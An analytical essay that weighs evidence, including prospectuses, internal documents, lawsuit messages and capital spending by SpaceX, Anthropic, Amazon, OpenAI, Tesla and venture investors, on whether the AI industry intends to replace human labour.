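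A prospectus can mislead both in its warnings and in its claims about the company's prospects. Lawyers list every danger they can think of, because shareholders can hardly sue over a danger the company described to them, so a warning doesn't show that the company expects the danger to occur. The company is also trying to sell its shares, and it can present its prospects as opinions rather than facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although the company may be liable if it left out facts whose omission makes the opinion misleading.

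Internal papers usually reach the public through leakers, journalists or opposing lawyers, who choose which pages to release. Many are proposals that one team wrote for its bosses. On Peter French's view, a proposal becomes the company's intention only when the people with authority adopt it.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

In the prospectus it published on 20 May 2026, SpaceX estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, divided into seven parts. The company called this "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history" (Fortune, 2026).

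| Part of the market | SpaceX's estimate |
|---|---|
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Starlink broadband | $870 billion |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion |
| Starlink mobile | $740 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |
| Space | $370 billion |

SpaceX counts the advertising as AI, which brings AI to $26.5 trillion, or 93 per cent of the total, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). A month before publication, Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) reported from a copy of the filing that SpaceX saw its largest opportunity in selling AI to businesses.

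*SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by Cape Fear Advisors, suggests that SpaceX's $22.7 trillion figure is an estimate of the world's digital economy, not the total pay of office workers the company might hope to replace. Mechanize, by contrast, sized its market by adding up wages. The $22.7 trillion estimate, about a fifth of global GDP, comes from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and five other states founded in 2020. Its definition of the digital economy covers any economic activity that relies on digital technology or gains significantly from it, including online shopping, card payments, streaming subscriptions and telephone networks.

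The filing supports this explanation without confirming it. SpaceX lists the organization's report among its 41 sources, and the two figures agree to the last digit. But when SpaceX explains its AI estimates, it mentions forecasts of demand for data-centre computing and its own assumptions about usage and prices, and not the digital economy. It also says that it excluded China and Russia from its global estimates. If the organization's figure covers the whole world, as it appears to, the match could be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that SpaceX forgot to take China out. SpaceX's account of its method doesn't connect the number with wages.

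The $22.7 trillion figure is also far too large for the market it describes. Cape Fear Advisors cites forecasts that businesses will spend between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion on software in 2030. It adds that SpaceX has almost no revenue from business applications, and that the filing neither describes a sales force nor sets aside capital to win more. SpaceX is spending heavily on AI models and data centres, but if it seriously planned to take that much from other businesses, it would presumably also be investing in sales.

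Companies have long exaggerated the size of their markets when selling shares. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) cites an estimate that counted every journey in 175 countries, including those on public transport, and WeWork's claim that renting out office space was a $1.6 trillion opportunity. A modest estimate can be just as poor a guide to what a company will do, since Amazon's 1997 prospectus mentioned only the $90 billion market for books. Dorothy Lund, who teaches securities law at Columbia, told Axios that the regulator could in theory challenge an exaggerated market but was very unlikely to do so in SpaceX's case. SpaceX had also protected itself by prefacing the claim with "we believe" and warning that its estimates might prove inaccurate.

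The $28.5 trillion figure is therefore very weak evidence that SpaceX wants to replace workers, and no evidence for the other two claims. It passes none of the four tests, since a company that cared only about its share price would have had just as much reason to publish it.

### Macrohard and the "sentient sun"

Macrohard, Musk's project to simulate a software company with AI, is better evidence. The prospectus describes it as still in development. In March 2026 Musk wrote on X that xAI and Tesla were building it together, and that it could in principle emulate the function of entire companies. He said xAI's Grok model would plan the work, while a Tesla system called Digital Optimus would monitor a computer screen and operate the keyboard and mouse, much as an office worker does.

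If Macrohard worked as Musk described, it would run a whole company with no staff left to assist, so it would replace labour. Musk would intend that in the same way as the insurer's board intends its job cuts. His account does fairly well on the audience test, because he has described the project in similar terms since 2025 and SpaceX included it in a document that carries legal liability. But describing Macrohard as "in development" commits SpaceX to very little. The project doesn't pass the design test, because Musk could easily expect software that does a company's work by itself to sell for more than software that helps the staff.

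A memo that SpaceX released when it took over xAI in February 2026 also comes closer to the language of succession. In it, Musk described the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" and extending the light of consciousness to the stars. He didn't say whose consciousness he meant, either there or in his later remarks.

Musk spent most of the memo arguing for putting solar-powered data centres into orbit, which SpaceX would be paid to launch, so "sentient sun" may mean little more than a very large number of satellites. He also looked forward to a civilisation on Mars, which he has always imagined as human. The memo is consistent both with wanting AI to succeed humanity and with wanting humans and machines to spread through space together.

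### What Anthropic told its investors

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) compares this with the earlier claims by Uber and SpaceX. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) that such a figure could make sense because Claude arguably does work such as coding from start to finish, which makes its market "essentially the labor market for that work output".

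Brunicki's interpretation is an investor's, not Anthropic's, but simple arithmetic supports it. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the analyst Ben Bajarin as saying that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. A $30 trillion market would be 20 times as large, so most of the money would have to come from wages or from spending on things that businesses don't yet buy.

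In the prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic compared its sales with its customers' total expenses. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay it $100,000 a year, and that those companies spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. The comparison suggests enormous room for growth, but it doesn't show which expenses Anthropic hopes to replace, because the total includes rent, fuel and raw materials as well as wages.

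Anthropic's prospectus mentions job displacement. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it treats this, like catastrophic accidents and the concentration of power, only as something that could cost Anthropic money. Chakravorti, who runs a register of harms from AI, notes that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of their skills. He would like the company to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else.

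His criticism is fair, but companies don't usually express remorse in a prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, points out that every company that goes public has to tell investors about its risks. Anthropic presents job losses as a source of trouble for itself, and its plan would not fail without them, which is consistent with their being a foreseen side effect. But a company that aimed to cause job losses would face the same trouble, and its lawyers would advise the same warning.

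The warnings do establish what Anthropic foresees, so the company could not later claim that nobody there had considered these outcomes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries".

The most direct statement about replacing human work concerns Anthropic's own staff. The company says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic says its rivals will beat it if it doesn't achieve this. The plan would automate some of the most highly paid work in the world, and the competition Anthropic gives as its reason would move almost any laboratory in its position.

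Commentators disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since a company could be far more open than others and still say less to investors than its chief executive says elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. On the audience test, the prospectus differs from his statements in emphasis but does not contradict them.

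The risk warnings don't seem to have hurt Anthropic's share sale, either. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares, and the price closed 17 per cent higher on 19 November, the first day of trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Because the company doesn't seem to have lost anything by including the warnings, they can't be used as proof of its sincerity.

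Anthropic did accept a real loss in a dispute that it describes in the filing. Nolan says it refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the two sides are still in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a security risk. This comes close to passing the cost test, although a reputation for principle may have attracted other customers. The loss suggests that Anthropic aims to keep people in charge of weapons, and a successionist would have little reason to accept a loss for that aim.

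Anthropic's legal purpose also mentions people. According to the first page of the prospectus, it is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors who wanted AI to replace humanity would struggle to reconcile that aim with their duties, but directors who wanted AI to take over most jobs could argue that everyone would benefit in the long run.

A worker who disagreed could not enforce those duties. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue if the directors neglect the interests of the people the company affects. In a listed company, that means 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law also requires the company to report at least every two years on how well it has served its public purpose. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

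### Amazon's plan to avoid hiring

Amazon's internal papers on warehouse robots, some of which Karen Weise of The New York Times obtained and described in October 2025, set numerical targets for avoiding human labour. Amazon's automation team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picked, packed and delivered. In 2024 executives told the board that they hoped to keep the American workforce flat while selling twice as many products by 2033, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75 per cent of operations.

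For example, Amazon's warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, employed about 4,000 people. Amazon expected that, once refitted with robots, the warehouse would handle 10 per cent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer workers, or up to about 36 per cent less labour per item. Warehouse workers leave often, so the company expected to make much of the reduction by not replacing those who left.

The papers also discussed replacing the words "automation" and "A.I." with "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot", which suggests collaboration with people. Another idea was to take a larger part in community events such as parades, to build an image as a good corporate citizen.

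Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It said it was not telling executives to avoid particular words, its community work had nothing to do with automation, and it planned to hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season. Udit Madan, who runs its worldwide operations, said savings in one part of the business did not show the total effect on jobs, since Amazon could use them to create jobs elsewhere.

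Amazon has a point about the 75 per cent, because a robotics team will set itself ambitious goals for robots. Its reply is weaker on the figure for 2033, which executives had presented to the board. A week after the article appeared, Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs, and in January 2026 it cut another 16,000. These cuts don't confirm the plan, because the documents were about warehouses.

This is the strongest documentary evidence that a very large employer intends to replace labour. The managers calculated how much robots would reduce hiring and made that reduction part of the plan, so it was an intended means and not just a side effect. Their goal, however, was to save 30 cents on every item, as any retailer would like to do.

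Amazon's hiring also suggests that it does not want to get rid of workers for its own sake. Since 2018 it has more than tripled its American workforce, to almost 1.2 million, because it needed people to handle its orders. If robots became more expensive than people, Amazon would probably start hiring again and so fail the persistence test.

The advice on wording is embarrassing for Amazon, and on the audience test it shows a gap between what managers planned and what they wanted the public to hear. But managers would have the same reason to say "cobot" whether they intended job losses or merely expected them. The gap was also only partial, because four months earlier Jassy had told all his staff, on a public website, that AI would probably shrink the corporate workforce.

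### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a definition of what such systems could do, although critics often quote it as a plan to replace workers. OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and said it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI.

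Still, OpenAI chose to define AGI by the work that people get paid for, when it could have used the ability to make discoveries or to teach. "Highly autonomous" also suggests systems that don't need a person to operate them. When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", which sounds much more like augmentation. The charter therefore supports the claim that OpenAI has aimed since 2018 to build machines able to replace most labour, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wants anyone to use them that way.

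OpenAI wrote the charter when it had almost no revenue, a year before it set up a company that could pay investors. But its founders had been discussing a for-profit structure since 2017, so they were already thinking about money. The charter therefore doesn't clearly pass the persistence test, even though the aim came before the profits.

In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would pass the cost test. By 2026 several laboratories were forecasting something like AGI within two years, and none had stopped to help another. OpenAI judges whether a rival meets the conditions, and could answer that none does.

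In older tax filings, OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it said only that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Critics took this to mean that the company was dropping both its commitment to safety and its indifference to profit. But the shorter version matches the mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the change may be as much about consistent wording as about new priorities.

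Microsoft and OpenAI used a very different definition of AGI between themselves. In December 2024 The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The definition was meant to settle when Microsoft would lose its right to OpenAI's newest technology, so it doesn't show that AGI was always about money. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, and Microsoft wouldn't have wanted OpenAI to escape the contract by declaring AGI early.

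A company could also make $100 billion in profit without replacing anybody. If 500 million people paid $20 a month for a chatbot that helped with their homework and recipes, its revenue would be $120 billion a year, which could produce that profit within a few years. The contract is evidence only of a commercial incentive. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed the claim.

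### Tesla's million robots

Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk in November 2025 that could give him about $1 trillion in shares over ten years. To earn each of its 12 parts, he has to raise Tesla's market value to a new level, up to $8.5 trillion, and meet one of 12 operating targets. Most of the targets concern profit. The others include a million robotaxis in commercial service and the delivery of a million robots.

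The robot target is worth roughly $80 billion to Musk if he meets all the others too. He meets it by delivering the robots, whatever their buyers do with them. Some may replace no paid worker, for example if a household buys one to fold laundry it never paid anyone to fold. If every robot went to a factory or warehouse and did the work of two people, they would replace two million workers, a little over 1 per cent of American employment. The robotaxis are a clearer case of replacement, because they do a taxi driver's job.

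The award is only modest evidence for the labour replacement claim, and it makes Musk's motives harder to judge from now on. Building humanoid robots through years of losses with no special reward would have been fair evidence of a personal aim. With $80 billion attached, he has a financial reason to continue whether or not he has that aim.

Musk gave another reason on a call with investors shortly before the vote. He said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had at least a strong influence over it, and wondered whether shareholders could remove him after he had built it. He was arguing for more votes at Tesla, so he had a reason to emphasize the danger. But the remark suggests that he wants a particular human to control the robots, which is close to the opposite of wanting them to succeed humans.

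### Private messages from Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. The case made public years of their emails and notes, including some from before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed to build the first general AI and "use it for individual empowerment", and Musk agreed.

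These messages do well on the audience test. In 2015, when OpenAI had no product to promote, Altman gave in private the same reasons that he and other founders have given in public ever since. The evidence is imperfect because he was trying to recruit Musk, a very rich man who feared Google. But a promise to beat Google would probably have been enough for Musk, so Altman would have had no need to invent an interest in empowering individuals if he had secretly hoped to replace workers or humanity.

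In 2017 Brockman asked himself in a private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Because he wasn't writing for an audience, this is unusually good evidence that he wanted to be rich. Founders who want a billion dollars have an ordinary incentive to build whatever sells. The entry isn't evidence that he wanted only money, and OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of picking lines out of context.

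The most bitter argument in the 2017 messages was about control. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that his proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI, and that it was a bad idea to make it possible for him to become a dictator. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. All of them assumed that some person or group would control AGI, and they were fighting over who it would be.

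Musk's testimony about Larry Page comes from the same case, but these messages are better evidence because people wrote them at the time. The 2017 messages are also evidence against the idea that Musk himself wanted machines to take over. According to OpenAI, he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and should therefore own most of the company. When the founders discussed who would control AGI after him, he talked about his children.

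## What investment patterns imply about replacing labour

Some critics think the AI industry's spending is better evidence of its intentions than any private email. They argue that nobody spends $1 trillion without a plan to get it back, and that workers' wages are the only source of money large enough.

### Hinton's inference

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known person to argue this. In a Bloomberg interview on 31 October 2025, he said the big companies were betting on AI causing "massive job replacement", because that was where the big money would be. Asked whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he said he believed they could not (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*).

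Written out, the inference has four steps.

1. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI.
2. The money that customers already spend on software cannot repay it.
3. Only wages are large enough to repay it.
4. So the investors must intend to capture wages.

Hinton has also put it more cautiously. At Georgetown University in November 2025, he told Senator Bernie Sanders that "one of the main sources of money" for the data centres and chips would be AI that does workers' jobs much more cheaply, according to Fortune. He had already mentioned another source to Bloomberg, the fees people pay to use chatbots. *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025) quotes him as saying of the world ten years from now, "We have no idea what's going to happen".

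In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers and that "the capitalist system" was to blame, remarks that Fortune repeated. He had earlier told Fortune that short-term profits were driving the companies' research. He doesn't accuse the companies of unusual malice, and if he is right, their spending reflects an ordinary commercial incentive on a very large scale.

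### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the largest spenders. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the capital expenditure each expected for 2026 as of late October.

| Company | Expected capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
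| Total | $720–740 billion |

The total is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Not all of it is for AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion on its cloud business, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and deliveries.

Amazon has said it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Analysts forecast that the four companies will spend a combined $1.04 trillion that year, according to a Jefferies research note summarised in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a broader forecast from the research firm TrendForce, which also includes Oracle and four Chinese companies. TrendForce expects this larger group to spend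 $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

The companies have also signed contracts that run well beyond next year. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, puts the future commitments of the four and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounts for over $1 trillion of that, nearly eight times as much as a year before. Meta has promised more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that haven't started and last up to 30 years. The totals include some commitments unrelated to AI, such as film and music licences.

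So the first step of the inference is true.

### What the spending has to earn

A company that buys equipment needs to recover the price before the equipment wears out, plus a return on the money tied up in it. The calculation is the same as for a loan with equal yearly repayments:

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where A is the amount the equipment must earn each year, C is its cost, r is the return the owner wants and n is the number of years it lasts. If $1 trillion of equipment lasts five years and the owner wants 10 per cent, A is about $264 billion. That is roughly 1.5 per cent of the $18 trillion that Mechanize's founders gave as the total pay of American workers.

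The table repeats the sum with the actual figures for the four companies, using the middle of the range for 2026.

| Spending | Needed each year | Share of US wages |
|---|---|---|
| $730 billion (2026) | $193 billion | 1.1% |
| $1.04 trillion (2027) | $274 billion | 1.5% |
| Both years together | $467 billion | 2.6% |
| $1.04 trillion a year for five years | $1.37 trillion | 7.6% |

The last row matters most for Hinton's argument. If the companies keep buying equipment at the 2027 rate, they will eventually have five years' worth running at once, and each year's worth has to earn its own return. Repaying the investment is therefore harder than a single year's spending suggests.

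The results depend on how long the equipment and buildings last. Google says that about 65 per cent of its recent technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If all four companies had the same mix and their buildings lasted 20 years, they would need to earn $139 billion a year on their 2026 spending instead of $193 billion. If better chips made everything obsolete in three years, they would need to earn $294 billion a year.

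These amounts are also what is left after paying for electricity, staff and research. If those costs took half of all revenue, the sales required would double, to about $2.7 trillion a year in the last row.

The second step of the inference therefore depends on how long the boom lasts. Bajarin estimates that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. The 2026 investment could earn its return from 13 per cent of that spending, or 26 per cent after running costs. Such a shift would hurt other software companies, but it would not be absurd. Five years of investment at the 2027 rate would need nearly twice the entire software budget. Hinton's claim that the money must come from somewhere else is weak for what companies have spent so far, but much stronger for what they seem to be planning.

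### Where the return could come from

The $264 billion could come from job cuts, but employers would have to cut more jobs than the table suggests, because they automate to save money. If AI cost a third of the wages it replaced, as it did for the insurer, employers would have to cut $792 billion in wages, or 4.4 per cent of the American total, to pay AI companies that much.

The gap could be much wider. Beliƫnas (2026), who writes a newsletter on financial technology, claims that companies spend three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. If that ratio held everywhere, employers would have to cut $8.8 trillion in wages, nearly half the American total, to produce the same $264 billion. AI companies could then replace a huge number of workers without recovering their investment.

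Higher output could also pay for the equipment. If AI made American workers 3 per cent more productive, and their output was worth only what they earn, the gain would be $540 billion a year. Employers could pay AI companies half of that, which would cover the $264 billion, and keep every worker. But they would keep everyone only if customers wanted the extra output, as with the call centre that answers more calls.

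Subscriptions alone would be unlikely to bring in $264 billion a year. That would take 1.1 billion people paying $20 a month, and although more than a billion people use AI, most don't pay for it.

Advertising, which brings in nearly all of Meta's money, is more promising. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, $13.4 billion more than a year before. Over a full year, that increase would come to about $53 billion, more than the roughly $37 billion Meta needs to earn from its 2026 spending. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that Meta showed more advertisements and charged more for them. Better AI for choosing advertisements could help explain both.

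But Meta's costs rose by $20.9 billion in the same quarter, so its operating profit fell by more than a third. Some of those costs were unrelated to AI. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) also attributes the increase to billions of dollars in legal settlements. Mark Zuckerberg said the investments were "paying off". They may be, but Meta's advertising sales would probably have grown even without the investments, and nobody outside the company can say by how much.

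Advertising looks weaker elsewhere. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters and Amazon's grew by 11 per cent, the slowest since the company began publishing the figure in 2022.

Microsoft and Amazon expect to earn the money mostly by renting out computers. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew by 48 per cent in a year, and customers have signed contracts worth $677 billion in future revenue, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Andy Jassy of Amazon thinks its cloud business could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years.

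Contracts like these are good evidence that the cloud companies are building for real customers. They don't fully answer Hinton, because some of the largest customers are AI laboratories. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic has to get that money from its own customers, and Microsoft is paid whether those customers want better tools, new products or fewer staff.

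Inferring intention from investment is the weakest of the four steps. R. A. Duff tested for intention by asking whether a plan would fail without the result. Microsoft's plan would not fail if every customer used its chips to design drugs or sell shoes and no one lost a job. An investor can also bet on an outcome without aiming at it, as a shop does when it stocks umbrellas before a wet winter. This comparison fits the shareholders and lenders who supply the money, but it fits AI companies slightly less well because they help cause the outcome.

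The equipment also doesn't show whether its owner prefers to assist workers or replace them, because the same chips can do both. It gives even less evidence about merging or succession. Fitzgerald counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence when reporting its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google.

### What start-ups are building

Investment in start-ups is more informative than investment in data centres, because a start-up has to choose a particular task to work on. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) compares those choices with what workers want. The Stanford University team included Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote *The Turing Trap*.

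Between January and May 2025, researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Workers first talked aloud about their jobs and considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI system to do each task entirely for them. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well AI could do each task at the time. The tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether each of the two ratings is high or low.

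| | Workers want automation | Workers don't want it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | Green Light | Red Light |
| AI can't do it yet | R&D Opportunity | Low Priority |

Workers were more favourable to automation than critics of the industry might expect. Their average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of tasks, and the most common reason, chosen in 69 per cent of favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the average was above the midpoint for only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One worker in that field wanted help with tedious steps in the workflow but asked for "No content creation".

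Shao and colleagues also asked how much people should stay involved in each task, on a scale from AI working alone to AI being useless without constant human help. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

To see where investment was going, the researchers looked at companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and had a language model match each company's description to the tasks. One company could match several tasks. Of these matches, 41.0 per cent were in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, where workers didn't want automation.

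That figure is close to what companies with no interest in workers' wishes would produce. Workers were favourable about fewer than half of the tasks, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would often have chosen unwanted ones. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task. The start-ups seem to have been indifferent to what workers wanted, which is a fair criticism, but they didn't seek out the tasks that workers most wanted to keep.

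The matching also can't show whether a product helps workers do a task or replaces them. A company whose software helps proofreaders and one whose software replaces them would both match "proofreading". The matching also counts a start-up with three employees the same as one with 300 and ignores how much investors put in. And a company's description of itself on an investor's website is partly advertising.

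In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues used American patents and employment data from 1940 to 2018 to separate technology that automates work from technology that augments it. They classed a patent as automation if its text resembled descriptions of an occupation's tasks, and as augmentation if it resembled descriptions of what the occupation produces. Employment shrank in occupations more exposed to automation patents and grew in those more exposed to augmentation patents. They also found that automation reduced demand for labour more after about 1980 than before, without a matching increase in the benefits of augmentation. The study ends before chatbots, and it measures how inventions affected jobs, which may differ from what the inventors intended.

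The training data that AI companies buy might offer more evidence of their aims. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for its AI. This shows that OpenAI wanted its models to do work that banks give to junior staff. It doesn't show whether banks would then have junior staff check the results, give them harder work or not hire them at all.

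### Investors who want the wage budget

Some venture capitalists have been fairly explicit about their aims. In *Services*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Sequoia in March 2026, partner Julien Bek distinguishes AI companies that sell a tool to a professional ("copilots") from those that sell the finished work to the professional's customer ("autopilots"). A business might pay $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant, and Bek thinks the next great company will earn the $120,000 by doing the accounts itself.

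Bek estimates that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. He writes that the total addressable market for autopilots is "all labour spend in a category", whether the workers are employees or contractors. This is more explicit than anything in SpaceX's prospectus.

He recommends starting with work that companies already outsource. Replacing an outsourcing contract is "a vendor swap", whereas replacing staff means reorganising the company, which customers resist. Once the AI improves, the autopilot can take on work done by employees. One of his examples is claims adjusting, which he values at $50–80 billion a year. The insurer with 1,000 claims staff does this work in-house, so it would be a customer in the second stage. A vendor swap is as hard on workers as a reorganisation, because jobs still disappear, but at the outsourcing firm and often in another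 country.

Bek also describes work that AI could do without taking anyone's job. He says the United States has lost about 340,000 accountants in five years and that three-quarters of its certified accountants are close to retirement. He adds that companies negotiate seriously only with their largest suppliers, because it isn't worth paying anyone to haggle with the rest. He thinks autopilots will meet the least resistance where there are shortages or neglected work, but the market he describes is far larger than either.

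Sequoia's plan treats wages as the source of revenue, so ending some of the work people now do for pay is an intended means, not a side effect. The plan still fails the design test, because Bek's argument for autopilots is about profit, and an investor with no opinion about workers could accept all of it. He thinks autopilots will make more money than copilots, partly because each new model from a big laboratory threatens to make a copilot redundant but makes an autopilot cheaper to run.

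Other investors have followed. Notion Capital's *Betting on Service-as-Software* endorses Bek's argument and says the firm has backed several such companies over 12 to 15 months.

### Buying companies in order to automate them

Some investors are buying companies that would otherwise be customers of software suppliers, so that they can reduce staff directly rather than rely on the customers to do it. Mascarenhas and Holmes, in *Microsoft’s Former Deals Chief to Join AI Roll-Ups Rush*, call this strategy one of the past year's most popular in private investing.

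General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, set aside $1.5 billion to create AI companies that each buy established service businesses in a particular industry, automate some of their tasks and use the extra cash to buy more businesses, according to *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think* (Loizos, 2025). For example, the firm gave Titan MSP $74 million to develop AI tools for companies that run other companies' computer systems, and Titan then bought one of those companies, RFA (Loizos, 2025).

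Thrive Holdings, an offshoot of one of OpenAI's investors, does much the same with accountants and IT support. It put $100 million into Shield Technology Partners, which buys stakes in small IT firms and uses AI to resolve their support tickets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (2026). Hornstein, in *SoftBank, Altimeter, D1 to Invest in Thrive Holdings’ $2 Billion Financing*, reports that several large backers of OpenAI and its rivals were joining the financing. OpenAI also owns part of Thrive Holdings. Deals of this kind have grown from small private purchases in 2023 to the takeovers of the asset manager Janus Henderson and the business travel agency Amex GBT, according to Catenaa.

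*The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups* reports that General Catalyst looks for labour-intensive businesses where AI could automate 30 to 70 per cent of the workflows, and hopes to raise their profit margins from 5–10 per cent to 30–40 per cent.

Suppose an accounting firm has revenue of $10 million and costs of $9.2 million, a margin of 8 per cent. To reach 35 per cent with the same customers, it would have to cut its costs to $6.5 million, and since most of its costs are salaries, it would have to cut many accountants' jobs. It could reach the same margin at its current costs by raising revenue to about $14.2 million, which would mean serving 42 per cent more customers with the same staff. TechSpot says the investors want both to cut costs and to reach more customers.

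These purchases come closest, of all the investment evidence, to showing an intention to replace labour. The investor chooses a business that employs many people relative to its profits, then controls how many people it employs, and has a target that is very hard to meet unless each customer needs less human work. But General Catalyst's $1.5 billion and the roughly $3 billion behind Thrive Holdings together amount to only about 0.6 per cent of what the four largest spenders are investing in 2026. Both firms also want higher margins, so they would presumably stop automating if it no longer raised them.

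### Other reasons to spend this much

The third step of Hinton's inference assumes that AI has to bring in new money. A company may also spend to protect the money it already makes. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from a search engine and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a competitor's AI will destroy that business. The expected loss is $20 billion a year. If the company requires a 10 per cent return, it would be worth spending up to about $76 billion on equipment that removed the danger for five years, even if AI never brought in new money.

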